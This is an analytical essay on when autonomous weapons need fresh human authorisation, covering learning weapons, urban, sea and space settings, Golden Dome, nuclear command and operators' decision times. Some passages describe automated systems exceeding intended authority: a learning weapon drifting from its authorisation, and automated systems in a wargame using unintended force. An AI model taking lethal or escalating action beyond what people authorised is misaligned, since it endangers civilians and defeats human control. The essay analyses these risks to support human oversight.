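If a weapon learns to attack closer to houses, the risk to civilians changes and its earlier legal review no longer covers what it does. Learning to aim further ahead of a moving vehicle matters less, because the weapon's goal stays the same and only its aim improves slightly. If lawyers review a learning weapon at intervals, each review has to cover its present behaviour and anything it could learn before the next one.

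Learning can also stop a weapon from detecting the uncertainty that should trigger a new decision. Suppose a weapon finds several tanks beside barns and comes to treat a barn as a sign that a tank is near. Its confidence scores for doubtful shapes beside barns will rise, so it will request authorisation less often. The commander, who does not know about the new rule, will be less able to predict what the weapon will attack. A change in what the weapon has learned should therefore be a reason for re-authorisation in itself, even if the software reports no uncertainty.

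The simplest precaution is to let a weapon collect data in flight but keep its software fixed until people have tested a new version. This is a minor limitation for a loitering weapon that destroys itself in its only attack, but a greater one for reusable aircraft and for networks in which one weapon could update the others within minutes of finding the first tank disguised with tyres.

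## How cities, the sea and space differ

An authorisation stays sound for longer in some places than in others. Amoroso and Tamburrini would relax their strict rule on the high seas and in deserts, and many people share their intuition that a weapon needs fewer fresh decisions in a predictable setting. A setting can be predictable in one respect and not in another, so it helps to split predictability into four things a military can measure.

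Turnover is how quickly people and objects move in and out, measured for example by the time it takes half the people near a point to leave. Civilian presence is the number of civilians per square kilometre. Distinctiveness is the share of the weapon's identifications that prove correct in that setting. Contact is the longest period the weapon is out of contact with anyone who could decide.

| Setting | Turnover | Civilian presence | Distinctiveness of targets | Contact |
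|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Seconds to minutes | Thousands per km² | Low, because fighters use ordinary vehicles and buildings | Often possible, but buildings and jamming interrupt it |
| Evacuated front line | Minutes to hours | Few | Moderate for vehicles, low for people who are wounded or surrendering | Often jammed |
| Sea surface | Hours | Ships' crews, concentrated in shipping lanes | High for warships | By satellite, unless the enemy jams it |
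| Seabed | Hours | Very few below the surface, many above it | High for submarines as a type, lower for their nationality | Slow or absent |
| Low orbit | Positions predictable for days | A few astronauts and thousands of civilian satellites | A rocket launch is obvious, but its purpose may not be | Nearly continuous, but with seconds to reply |

Commanders can change some of these conditions. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) lists keeping civilians out for the duration of an operation among its controls on the environment. This is easier at sea, where a navy can warn ships away from an area, than in a working city, where an army cannot keep everyone off the streets.

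### Premises that last less than a minute

If a small warhead endangers everyone within 25 metres, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second can cross that 50-metre-wide circle in 36 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour can cross it in under four. A commander's belief that nobody is near the target may therefore be out of date before the weapon has finished its dive.

Other assumptions stay true much longer, even in a city. A building full of ammunition this morning will probably still be full of it tonight. A commander attacking that building may need to check the street again just before impact but not need new intelligence about what is inside.

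A commander can study the area a strike would endanger much more closely when the weapon flies to a fixed point than when it searches for a target. If the five-by-ten-kilometre rectangle from the earlier example lay over a city with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, about 250,000 people would live inside it, and a single strike would endanger about ten of them on average. A commander sending the weapon to a known building can have that street watched for days, learn when the school nearby closes, and pick the quietest hour. If the weapon is searching, the ten people could be anywhere in the rectangle, and nobody can study fifty square kilometres of streets that closely.

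When a weapon searching a city finds a target, it must not fire unless someone first judges the danger to civilians.

A drone that drops below the rooftops can lose its radio signal in the last seconds of flight. Russian and Ukrainian pilots avoid this by controlling many of their drones through a thin optical cable that unrolls behind each aircraft. Jamming does not affect the cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Where a cable is practical, a military cannot easily argue that jamming forced it to let the weapon decide alone.

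### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that software had guided the drone without a human operator. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians.

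The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage from this drone and others of the same type, the Molniya. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained small commercial computers costing a few hundred dollars. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted and held images of the terrain for navigation, along with code showing which kinds of object the drone should recognise and attack.

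On this account, a person chose the petrol station before launch, and the software was to choose the exact point of impact on arrival, probably a propane tank. But before it reached the station, the drone failed to fly around a nearby building and exploded there.

If the drone had no antenna, nobody could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the attack after launch. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones, but Meduza points out that its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people, so readers have to rely on the Ukrainian investigators' account of it. It is also unclear whether the software had picked out a tank before the crash. The drone seems to have killed the three people because it failed to avoid an obstacle, and there is no sign that the software mistook a person for a target.

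Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the tanks, but according to the reports, the operators also selected a particular petrol station. The attack was therefore closer to a flight to a fixed point than to a search of the city, and the operators could have known a good deal about the site before sending the drone.

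The authorisation does not appear to have become outdated, since anyone who attacks a petrol station in a city can expect to find drivers and staff there. A pilot with a video link might have steered around the building, or seen people and turned away. But re-authorisation protects civilians only if the person giving it is willing to spare them, and the first authorisation gives little reason to assume that.

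Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a stronger point, that once a drone is out of contact, only what people did before launch can count towards their liability. By then the software has learned to recognise a type of object, but no one has shown it the actual target. A propane tank is easy to recognise, but its shape, unlike the radar signal that a Harpy follows, does not indicate whether it is a lawful target.

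### The test near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian test of fully autonomous drones took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. It became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist reported the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account. The drones' task was to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

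Ten quadcopters flew without a data link in a test reported in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later sent ordinary drones to inspect the area and concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed one truck.

If this account is right, people chose the area, switched on the autonomous mode and launched the drones, but nobody chose the soldiers or the truck. One authorisation covered ten weapons and every target they might find, and no second decision was possible.

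The published accounts contain little more than this, and it rests on one man's unconfirmed word. They do not give the size of the area, the length of the flight, how the software recognised its targets or what the commander knew about the area beforehand. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check afterwards whether an attack was lawful.

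Soldiers can gain protection from attack within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that attacks everything in its area gives them no way to do so. This problem remains even on a front line like the one around Bakhmut, where few civilians can have stayed close to the positions after two years of fighting and one authorisation might otherwise last.

The inspection flights also cast doubt on whether the drones needed so much authority. Pilots could fly cameras over the area later, so they might have been able to do so just before the attack too. Jamming may have been heavier around the time of the attack, but the published accounts do not establish that.

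Ukraine officially prohibits fully autonomous attacks on people. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke described talks between the government and defence companies about relaxing the rules. Meduza cites Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying the country has also tested software that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August.

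### A torpedo that waits on the seabed

Underwater weapons have worked without human contact for decades. The best-known example is CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", which the US Navy introduced in 1979 and has since retired. It was a torpedo inside a capsule moored to the seabed. The capsule listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When it detected a submarine within range, it released the torpedo, which searched for the target with its own sonar.

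The CAPTOR mine could wait months for a target, so the sailors who laid it decided to attack long before it fired. It would meet the American directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive exempts mines.

The Navy has been developing a successor called Hammerhead, and plans to have large uncrewed submarines such as the Orca lay it. Weeks might then pass between the last human decision and the first possible attack, and the premises of that decision could begin to fail before the mine was laid.

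Other underwater weapons are sent to a known place. In December 2025, Ukraine's security service said that its Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had struck a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. Russia denied that the submarine was damaged. It is not publicly known whether a person steered the drones all the way to the target. But a submarine tied up at a pier is about as stable a target as a ship can be, so a decision to strike made a few hours earlier might well have still been sound.

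Communication is the main difficulty underwater. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio waves within a very short distance. Very low frequency signals reach perhaps 20 metres down. They carry little data and need huge transmitters on land, so a submerged weapon could receive an order this way but could not reply. Sound travels much further through water, at about 1,500 metres per second. A vehicle can also surface and use a satellite, but this may give away its position.

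The delay in underwater communication can still leave time for a human decision. Suppose a moored weapon can hear a submarine one kilometre away and has an acoustic link to a radio buoy 15 kilometres away. A request for authorisation takes ten seconds to reach the buoy, and the reply takes another ten to come back. A submarine moving at ten knots, about five metres per second, needs more than six minutes to cross the middle of the weapon's detection area, so someone ashore would have several minutes to decide. The obstacle is keeping such a link working for months without the enemy finding the buoy or hearing the signals.

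### How simple the sea really is

The first argument for treating the sea as a simple environment is that it contains few objects. Submarines sound different from cargo ships, and almost all submarines belong to navies. There are no houses, and few people other than submariners are below the surface.

This works best far from shore. In a busy strait, rare mistakes add up. Suppose 200 merchant ships pass over a weapon every day for 90 days, or 18,000 passages in all. If the weapon mistakes one ship in 10,000 for a submarine, it will release about two torpedoes at merchant ships. If only two enemy submarines pass in the same period, about half of its attacks will be on merchant ships.

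Designers can reduce this danger by setting a minimum running depth so that the torpedo passes beneath ships' hulls, but an enemy submarine near the surface would then escape. The setting also does not protect friendly or neutral submarines, which may be at the same depth as an enemy one.

A submarine's nationality is much harder to establish than its type. Russia, China, India, Iran, Vietnam and Algeria have all operated Russian-designed Kilo-class submarines, so a weapon that recognised the class perfectly from its sound might still be unable to determine whose submarine it was. Neutral submarines may lawfully pass through international straits while submerged, so the weapon cannot treat every submerged submarine in a strait as hostile. Some sonar contacts are not vessels at all. During the Falklands War in 1982, British forces reportedly fired torpedoes at contacts that turned out to be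 whales.

Surface ships are easier to identify, partly because most merchant ships broadcast their name and position. But some crews turn off their transmitters or send false data, and the broadcasts do not reach a weapon on the seabed. A neutral merchant ship is normally protected from attack, but it can lose this protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. A weapon that identifies ships by engine sound would not detect that change in legal status.

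The long wait is the most serious problem. During a three-month deployment, the two sides may agree a ceasefire, a neutral country may begin escorting its ships through the area, or the commander's own navy may change its patrol routes. The weapon could not recognise any of these events by sound, so it may attack a submarine of the type it was built to target after the war has ended.

People ashore will usually know about ceasefires, neutral traffic and friendly patrols, so a fresh decision at sea does not always require the live pictures from the weapon that one in a city might. A navy could make a moored weapon disarm itself unless it received a coded signal of only a few bytes every two weeks. A passing vessel or uncrewed vehicle could send the signal by sound from a distance. The officer approving the signal would first check for all three.

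This is slower than asking about each target, and it would not catch a neutral submarine that arrived unannounced. But it deals with political changes, which the weapon is least able to detect. Like any re-authorisation, it also fails more safely than a recall signal, because the weapon disarms if the enemy blocks the re-authorisation, although the navy then loses some of its barrier against submarines. Navies are already familiar with weapons that disarm themselves, because treaties put time limits on some mines.

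### Why space leaves so little time

Space looks like the most predictable setting. A satellite 500 kilometres up circles the Earth about every 95 minutes, and operators can work out where it will be tomorrow. They can usually reach it by radio, directly or through other satellites. But the events that matter most to a missile defence last only a few minutes.

On 27 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile defence for the United States, later named Golden Dome. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could destroy missiles in their boost phase, while their engines are still burning. It set out requirements for interceptors, sensors and supply chains but none for human decisions about firing.

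These interceptors are not yet operational. In *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, Scoles (2026) explains that satellites would detect a launch and pass the missile's path to an interceptor, which would try to hit it before it released its warhead or decoys. Each interceptor would be close enough to reach a missile for only part of its orbit, so the system would need many. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates that about 1,900 would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth. The Congressional Budget Office found that defending against ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time would take about 7,800.

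The boost phase of a solid-fuel intercontinental missile typically lasts about 170 seconds, according to *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract in the American Physical Society's meeting archive. A missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. If satellites need 40 of those seconds to detect the launch and establish the missile's path, and an interceptor needs 90 to reach it, 20 seconds remain for a decision. According to the abstract, missile designers could also shorten the boost phase, which could eliminate those 20 seconds.

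In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) doubt that such a defence is worth building. They argue that Russia and China could easily deploy effective countermeasures, leaving the United States with an expensive but brittle system. If they are right, giving up a human decision on each shot would bring less protection than the system's supporters expect.

### What officials have said about human control

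General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, made the clearest official statement on 14 September 2026. He said that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the military can automate more of it as the threat accelerates (reported in Gopalaswamy and Dant, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, 2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior American officers also see a key role for AI in the system's command and control.

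Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme and agree that nobody could approve each shot in a large attack. They object that Guetlein described a slider without explaining who moves it. Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out alone, and which it must refuse. An adversary might also learn what moves the slider. They found no rule for connecting sensors to interceptors in the contracts awarded so far, although the Space Force has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion for prototype interceptors by 2028.

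An officer who moves the slider to automatic fire authorises every interception until someone moves it back. That authorisation could expire after an hour unless the officer renewed it, and it could cover only launches from named regions. People may have time to reassess the crisis at each renewal, even if they do not have time to decide about each missile.

Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model. Its system can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection without human approval, because people wrote the rules in advance and have rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is useful but limited, because a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false launch detection could make an interceptor destroy another country's rocket.

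Even good communications help only if the weapon can reach someone with both the authority and the information to answer a request for authorisation. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and, as Gopalaswamy and Dant recount, nobody had the authority to act.

### Rockets with unclear purposes

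A rocket's engines are easy to see from orbit, but in the first two minutes a satellite launch and a missile launch may look much the same. Some space launchers use parts of retired missiles. Countries and companies attempted more than 250 orbital launches in 2024, about five a week.

Advance notice of a launch helps if it reaches the right people. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews feared it was an American missile fired from a submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. People had several minutes to realise that the rocket was no threat, but an automated interceptor with 20 seconds to respond would have needed the launch notice in its software beforehand.

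Debris makes mistakes in space unusually hard to contain. When an interceptor hits a missile during its boost phase, most of the pieces fall back to Earth, although the warhead may survive and land in a country that has no part in the conflict. Destroying a satellite creates a longer-lasting danger because the pieces stay in orbit. China's destruction of one of its own satellites in 2007 created more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track, many of which endangered other countries' satellites for years. Limiting the area in which the weapon could operate would not have confined that harm.

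On the same day as Guetlein's remarks, Troy Meink, the secretary of the air force, said that the United States has space control weapons in orbit. If any of them can destroy a satellite, an operator may have hours to study the target's predictable orbit before attacking. It would therefore be wrong to use the lack of time in missile defence as a reason to automate every attack in space.

### Whether predictable settings need fewer decisions

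A weapon over a city needs more decisions per hour than one moored in a quiet sea. Suppose a relevant fact changes every five minutes on a city street, but once a month around the moored weapon. The commander of the weapon over the city then has far more reason to decide again within the next hour.

The answer can differ when changes are counted per mission. To use invented figures, two changes would occur on average during a ten-minute flight to a fixed point in the city, and three during a 90-day deployment on the seabed. Any slow-changing setting loses its advantage if the weapon stays there long enough. Predictability therefore supports a longer interval between authorisations, but it doesn't support leaving a weapon armed indefinitely.

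A satellite's path, a submarine's sound and a propane tank's shape are all predictable, but none of them shows whether an attack is lawful. That depends on facts such as a ceasefire, a target's flag or a rocket's payload, which can change or remain unknown while everything the weapon measures stays the same.

Even in a nearly empty place, far from city traffic, a single friendly aircraft can make the setting ambiguous. Gopalaswamy and Dant recount how, on 28 January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a small American outpost in the Jordanian desert, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor. The attack killed three of the soldiers the defence was supposed to protect and wounded more than 40 other people.

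Fresh authorisation seems least necessary on short missions against distinctive military targets, far from civilians and neutrals, when no political change is likely before the weapon returns. A two-hour search for a warship in open ocean might reasonably need no new human decision. A search of the same length over a city would need one before every strike. If the communications link could not support that, the commander should send the weapon only to a fixed, recently observed point.

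## Whether a larger threat calls for more or fewer human decisions

A larger threat means that delay can do more harm. If a missile is ten seconds from a ship with 200 people on board and the crew has to approve the interceptor, the ship may be lost before they do. But large threats also lead militaries to use powerful weapons, often in a crisis where one wrong shot could widen a war, so mistakes can do more harm too. People who agree that a threat is serious can therefore disagree about whether it calls for more re-authorisation or less.

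Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argues for fewer requests for human authorisation in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by CNAS, a Washington research institute. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small guided warheads over a group of vehicles. Each warhead picks its own vehicle and strikes within seconds, so approving every engagement would require 40 operators, each watching one warhead. This is a good argument against approving every engagement, but not against one decision per attack, which could cover all 40 warheads just as it covered the three strikes on the column in the earlier example.

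Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, note that concern about proper use has grown as weapons have become more powerful, and that nuclear weapons need especially strict safeguards. They add that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and still has meaningful control. On this view, a human can still make the decision when a fast threat leaves little time for it.

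The Pentagon faced this trade-off with the LOCAAS, a loitering weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile ballistic-missile launchers. The launchers were a serious threat and moved soon after firing. The weapon could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any launcher that matched its target library. According to the CNAS paper, the LOCAAS passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially on longer missions or over larger areas. A data link could have let an operator check each target, but it would have added costs and vulnerabilities.

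### The damage a weapon can do before someone corrects it

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) assesses the risk of error by combining the probability of a failure with its consequences. The consequences depend on how much damage a weapon can do before a person corrects it, which Scharre calls the weapon's damage potential. This potential rises with the power of the warhead, the vulnerability of the targets, the delay before anyone can intervene, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the weapon's reach.

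Identical weapons usually share the same software flaws, so Scharre would add up the potential damage from every weapon of a type in use at one time. People make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one.

Scharre compares four weapons that could use the same sensor and software to attack radars. The two drones are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Time in flight | What a person decides | Wrong targets before a person can correct the fault |
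|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | About 4.5 minutes | Each launch, at a known or likely radar | One |
| Harpy, a loitering weapon | Over 2.5 hours | Each launch, over a wide area | One for each Harpy already in the air |
| Drone that asks before firing | Hours | Each target | One |
| Drone that fires without asking | 8 to 24 hours | Each mission | As many as it has missiles |

Capping the number of rounds each authorisation covers can limit the damage from a fault. Suppose, as an invented example, that a gun fires one round at a new target every ten seconds, and its operator needs 60 seconds to notice a fault and stop it. If the software starts to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, the gun wrongly engages six targets. If each authorisation covers only two rounds, it engages two and then waits for a new authorisation.

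The number of wrong engagements is the smallest of *T*/*t*, *M* and *k*, where *T* is the time a person needs to intervene, *t* the time between engagements, *M* the number of rounds on board and *k* the number of rounds per authorisation. If *T*/*t* is 6, *M* is 20 and *k* is 2, a faulty gun would make 2 wrong engagements, or 6 without the limit per authorisation. Ten guns with the same fault would make 20 with the limit and 60 without it, so a commander also needs a limit for the whole group.

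An operator who renews at once by reflex, without looking at the results, will still allow six wrong engagements in the first minute.

The same limit can be dangerous in a real attack. If 12 missiles arrive ten seconds apart and each renewal takes 20 seconds, the gun falls ten seconds further behind at every renewal and engages the last missile 50 seconds late. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in that time, so the last one would probably have hit the ship already.

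### Defending ships and bases against missiles

Human approval for each shot is sometimes possible even against fast weapons. An American system called C-RAM protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars track the incoming rounds, and its software marks zones around friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the area before pressing a button to authorise the engagement. Scharre prefers this arrangement where time allows and compares the operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast.

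At least 30 countries have defences with a mode that fires without waiting for human approval. Research supports using such modes against raids too large for a crew to handle, as long as the crew can quickly take back control. The ability to take back control matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons but accepts much the same practice. In one example, a frigate's defences fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles, and the crew uses the autonomous mode only briefly and on the open sea. Sauer considers this human control even though nobody approves each shot. As with the Golden Dome slider, the authorisation is the decision to switch on the mode.

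The stricter practice on bases makes sense because a single mortar round usually does far less damage than a missile that can sink a ship, and a busy airfield has more friendly aircraft to hit by mistake.

### Attacks on people

Speed is a much weaker reason to skip approval when the attackers are on foot. During a ten-second request for approval, a person running at five metres per second covers 50 metres, while the anti-ship missile covers three kilometres. Scharre therefore doubts that autonomous weapons against people have much military use. An unattended vehicle might need to protect itself from tampering, but Scharre suggests non-lethal means for that.

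Sauer would require a person to trigger every shell from a tank's AI-assisted gun in a city, and to understand the situation well enough to make an informed decision. The main reason is human dignity. Sauer argues that letting software decide to kill reduces a person to a data point, which wrongs enemy soldiers as well as civilians. This argument does not depend on how many mistakes the software makes or how many attackers there are.

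Yet Sauer makes an exception for extreme danger. If a mass attack by missiles and perhaps crewed aircraft threatened to overwhelm the frigate, the crew could rely on autonomous fire to survive, even if this inadvertently endangered the people in the aircraft. Sauer thinks others could judge this acceptable afterwards, which is weaker than permitting it in advance. Still, the exception shows that a large enough threat can affect even an argument based on dignity.

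### What the defensive exception depends on

The usual exception for defensive weapons is easiest to justify when the targets are objects, the weapon has a short range and the attack is obvious. The justification is much weaker if any of these conditions is missing.

When a target may have people inside, a mistake can kill them, as happened when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A crew could limit the autonomous mode to objects that fly faster than any crewed aircraft in the area and approve each attack on slower ones. This would protect airliners, but it would slow the defence against cruise missiles that fly at similar speeds.

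A longer range puts many more bystanders within reach. A gun with a range of two kilometres covers about 13 square kilometres, while a missile with a range of 100 kilometres covers about 31,400, or 2,500 times as much. That larger area may include several air routes and another country's airspace. The longer range can also give the crew time to ask for a decision, because they may detect a distant target minutes before it becomes dangerous.

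It may also be unclear whether an attack is under way. A missile diving at a ship leaves little doubt, but an aircraft flying towards the ship may be attacking, testing its defences or following a commercial route. Radar can measure the aircraft's course and speed but not the pilot's intention.

The exception also assumes there are people to protect. Scharre describes three settings for an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact with its operators. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets people have already approved and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may also attack new targets. Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous setting might be justified, but if the enemy destroys an empty vehicle, its owner loses only a machine, whereas a mistaken shot in self-defence could kill a pilot. In a tense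 area where no fighting has begun, the fail-safe setting is usually the better choice.

### Decisions that could start or widen a war

A two-round limit gives little protection if the first wrong shot can start a war. The human decision has to come before that shot.

Scharre compares the Harpy with a reusable drone. A Harpy cannot return, so launching one amounts to a decision to use force. A reusable drone can patrol a disputed area before any fighting, but if it can also fire without human authorisation, its commander may have delegated the decision to begin hostilities. Commanders might be tempted to send one during a crisis because it puts no crew at risk and can react quickly even under jamming. The drone could correctly identify an enemy warship and attack it when nobody wanted a battle.

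Militaries may also loosen control deliberately to signal resolve. Sauer cites a 2020 wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which players set their simulated forces to "full auto" for this reason. In one case, the automated systems responded to an unexpected situation with force that the players had not intended. One game cannot show how often this would happen in a real crisis.

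Sauer and Scharre both compare this danger to stock-market crashes in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can follow. Regulators can halt a market, but Scharre points out that no equivalent authority can stop two armies. Both writers therefore want people to keep the power to stop an escalation. Their opponents can fairly reply that the side that waits for a human decision may lose its ships first, especially once missiles are in the air. Before then, someone who knows the state of the crisis should authorise the first shot, and an operator may not know it even with a perfect view of the target.

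### Nuclear weapons

With nuclear weapons, the threat and the harm from an error are both as large as they can be, and leaders may have only minutes to decide. Yet almost nobody wants to remove the human decision. Sauer found only one exception in the literature, an American article from 2019. In 2024 the United States and China jointly declared that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*).

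People who argue for a human decision usually cite the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. On 26 September 1983, a new warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov's orders were to report an attack to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction instead. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he did not fully trust the system. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

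Petrov's case is strong evidence that a person can catch an error that software misses. It does not prove that he prevented a nuclear war, since nobody knows how his superiors would have responded to a report of an attack. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the reported attack was so small. If the system had shown 500 missiles, the size of the attack would have been a reason to believe the alarm.

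Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat of retaliation deters only if the enemy believes it, and an automatic response may be more believable because no leader can lose their nerve. But it would also remove the people who might question a false alarm.

A person in charge of the launch may still rely on software to a greater or lesser extent. American warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) says that AI could improve how they process and verify information and present it to people. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

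Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, suggests adapting safeguards from nuclear forces for large AI-controlled ones, such as requiring more than one party to agree before committing the force and limiting how much of the force any one point in the command network can reach. A more powerful weapon may therefore call for more people in each decision as well as more frequent decisions.

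### When the threat is overstated

A commander who loosens control because of a large threat is relying on an estimate of that threat, which both people and software can exaggerate. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In a CNAS paper, Work attributes the mistake to overload, because the ship's commanders were dealing with several threats at once near a commercial air route, and he thinks better automation might have prevented it.

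Software can also help exaggerate a threat. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the military made plans to act on the report, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Keating writes that military planes were in the air before the error was found, and that one source thought the incident "almost started a war". The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), and it is not publicly known how the analyst used AI or how the error was found. No autonomous weapon was involved, but a commander could have used the report as a reason to loosen control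 over one.

Overstating a threat does more harm when the threat is large, as another invented example shows. A ship's crew sees an object that is either a missile, which would kill 400 people, or an airliner carrying 200. If they fire at once, they will certainly destroy it. If they ask for a decision first, they have a 10 per cent chance of being too late to stop a missile, but a 50 per cent chance of recognising an airliner and sparing it.

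Suppose the true probability of a missile is 60 per cent. Asking then leads to 24 deaths on average (0.6 × 0.1 × 400) and prevents 40 (0.4 × 0.5 × 200), so the crew should ask. But if they are frightened and put the probability at 90 per cent, they will expect asking to lead to 36 deaths and prevent only ten, and will fire at once. If the missile could kill only 40 people, the same overestimate would not stop them from asking, because they would expect asking to lead to fewer than four deaths and still prevent ten.

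Commanders can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what evidence permits the autonomous mode. For example, they could require two independent radars to track an object flying faster than any airliner. The mode could also expire after a few minutes unless renewed. A frightened crew could not loosen control on a feeling alone. However, a slow cruise missile would not meet the speed requirement, and it might get through while the crew waited for approval.

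## What a person can decide in the time available

Re-authorisation protects people only if the operator has time to decide. The operator has to notice the request, understand the scene, judge whether the attack is still justified, and press a button. Pressing the button takes the least time, so an operator can approve an attack before understanding the scene.

### How long each step takes

Researchers have rarely timed these steps in weapons crews. The closest measurements come from drivers taking over from self-driving cars, who must also make sense of a moving scene after doing something else.

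People can notice a problem and respond quickly, though Cummings writes in Technology and Society that even someone paying full attention needs about half a second.

Understanding takes much longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting one to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. The longer they watched, the more accurately they placed the cars, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds, probably because people have to find the cars before they can track them.

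These participants were young, came from an engineering university and had nothing else to do, so ordinary drivers may need longer. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel et al., 2016) compared drivers who took over at short notice with drivers who had been in control throughout. Those taking over needed at least eight seconds' warning to spot a hidden hazard as well as the others did.

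| Step | What researchers timed in drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Looking up from another task after a warning | About 0.5 seconds |
| Understanding | Working out where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Understanding | Spotting a hidden hazard as well as a driver already in control | At least 8 seconds |
| Understanding | Judging the other cars' speeds | 20 seconds or more |
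| Acting | Putting hands on the wheel after a warning | About 1.5 seconds |

People also vary widely in how long they need. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car, according to EE World. A time limit based on the average driver would be too short for many others.

The table has no figure for judging whether civilian harm would be excessive, because drivers don't have to make that decision. Devitt argues that training can speed up practised responses to a point, but not slow, deliberate reasoning, although she notes that psychologists dispute such a sharp division. A crew can rehearse recognising a missile until it takes a second or two. Weighing the destruction of a tank against harm to the family in the house beside it depends on facts about that house, which is one reason to work through such decisions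 in simulation before launch.

A glance can still be useful, mainly for spotting what is obvious. In a 1988 experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers but only 30 per cent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 per cent of the obvious cancers and 74 per cent of the subtle ones. An operator might likewise see at a glance that a street is full of people but miss that a tank's crew has left.

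### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British inquiry's findings are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

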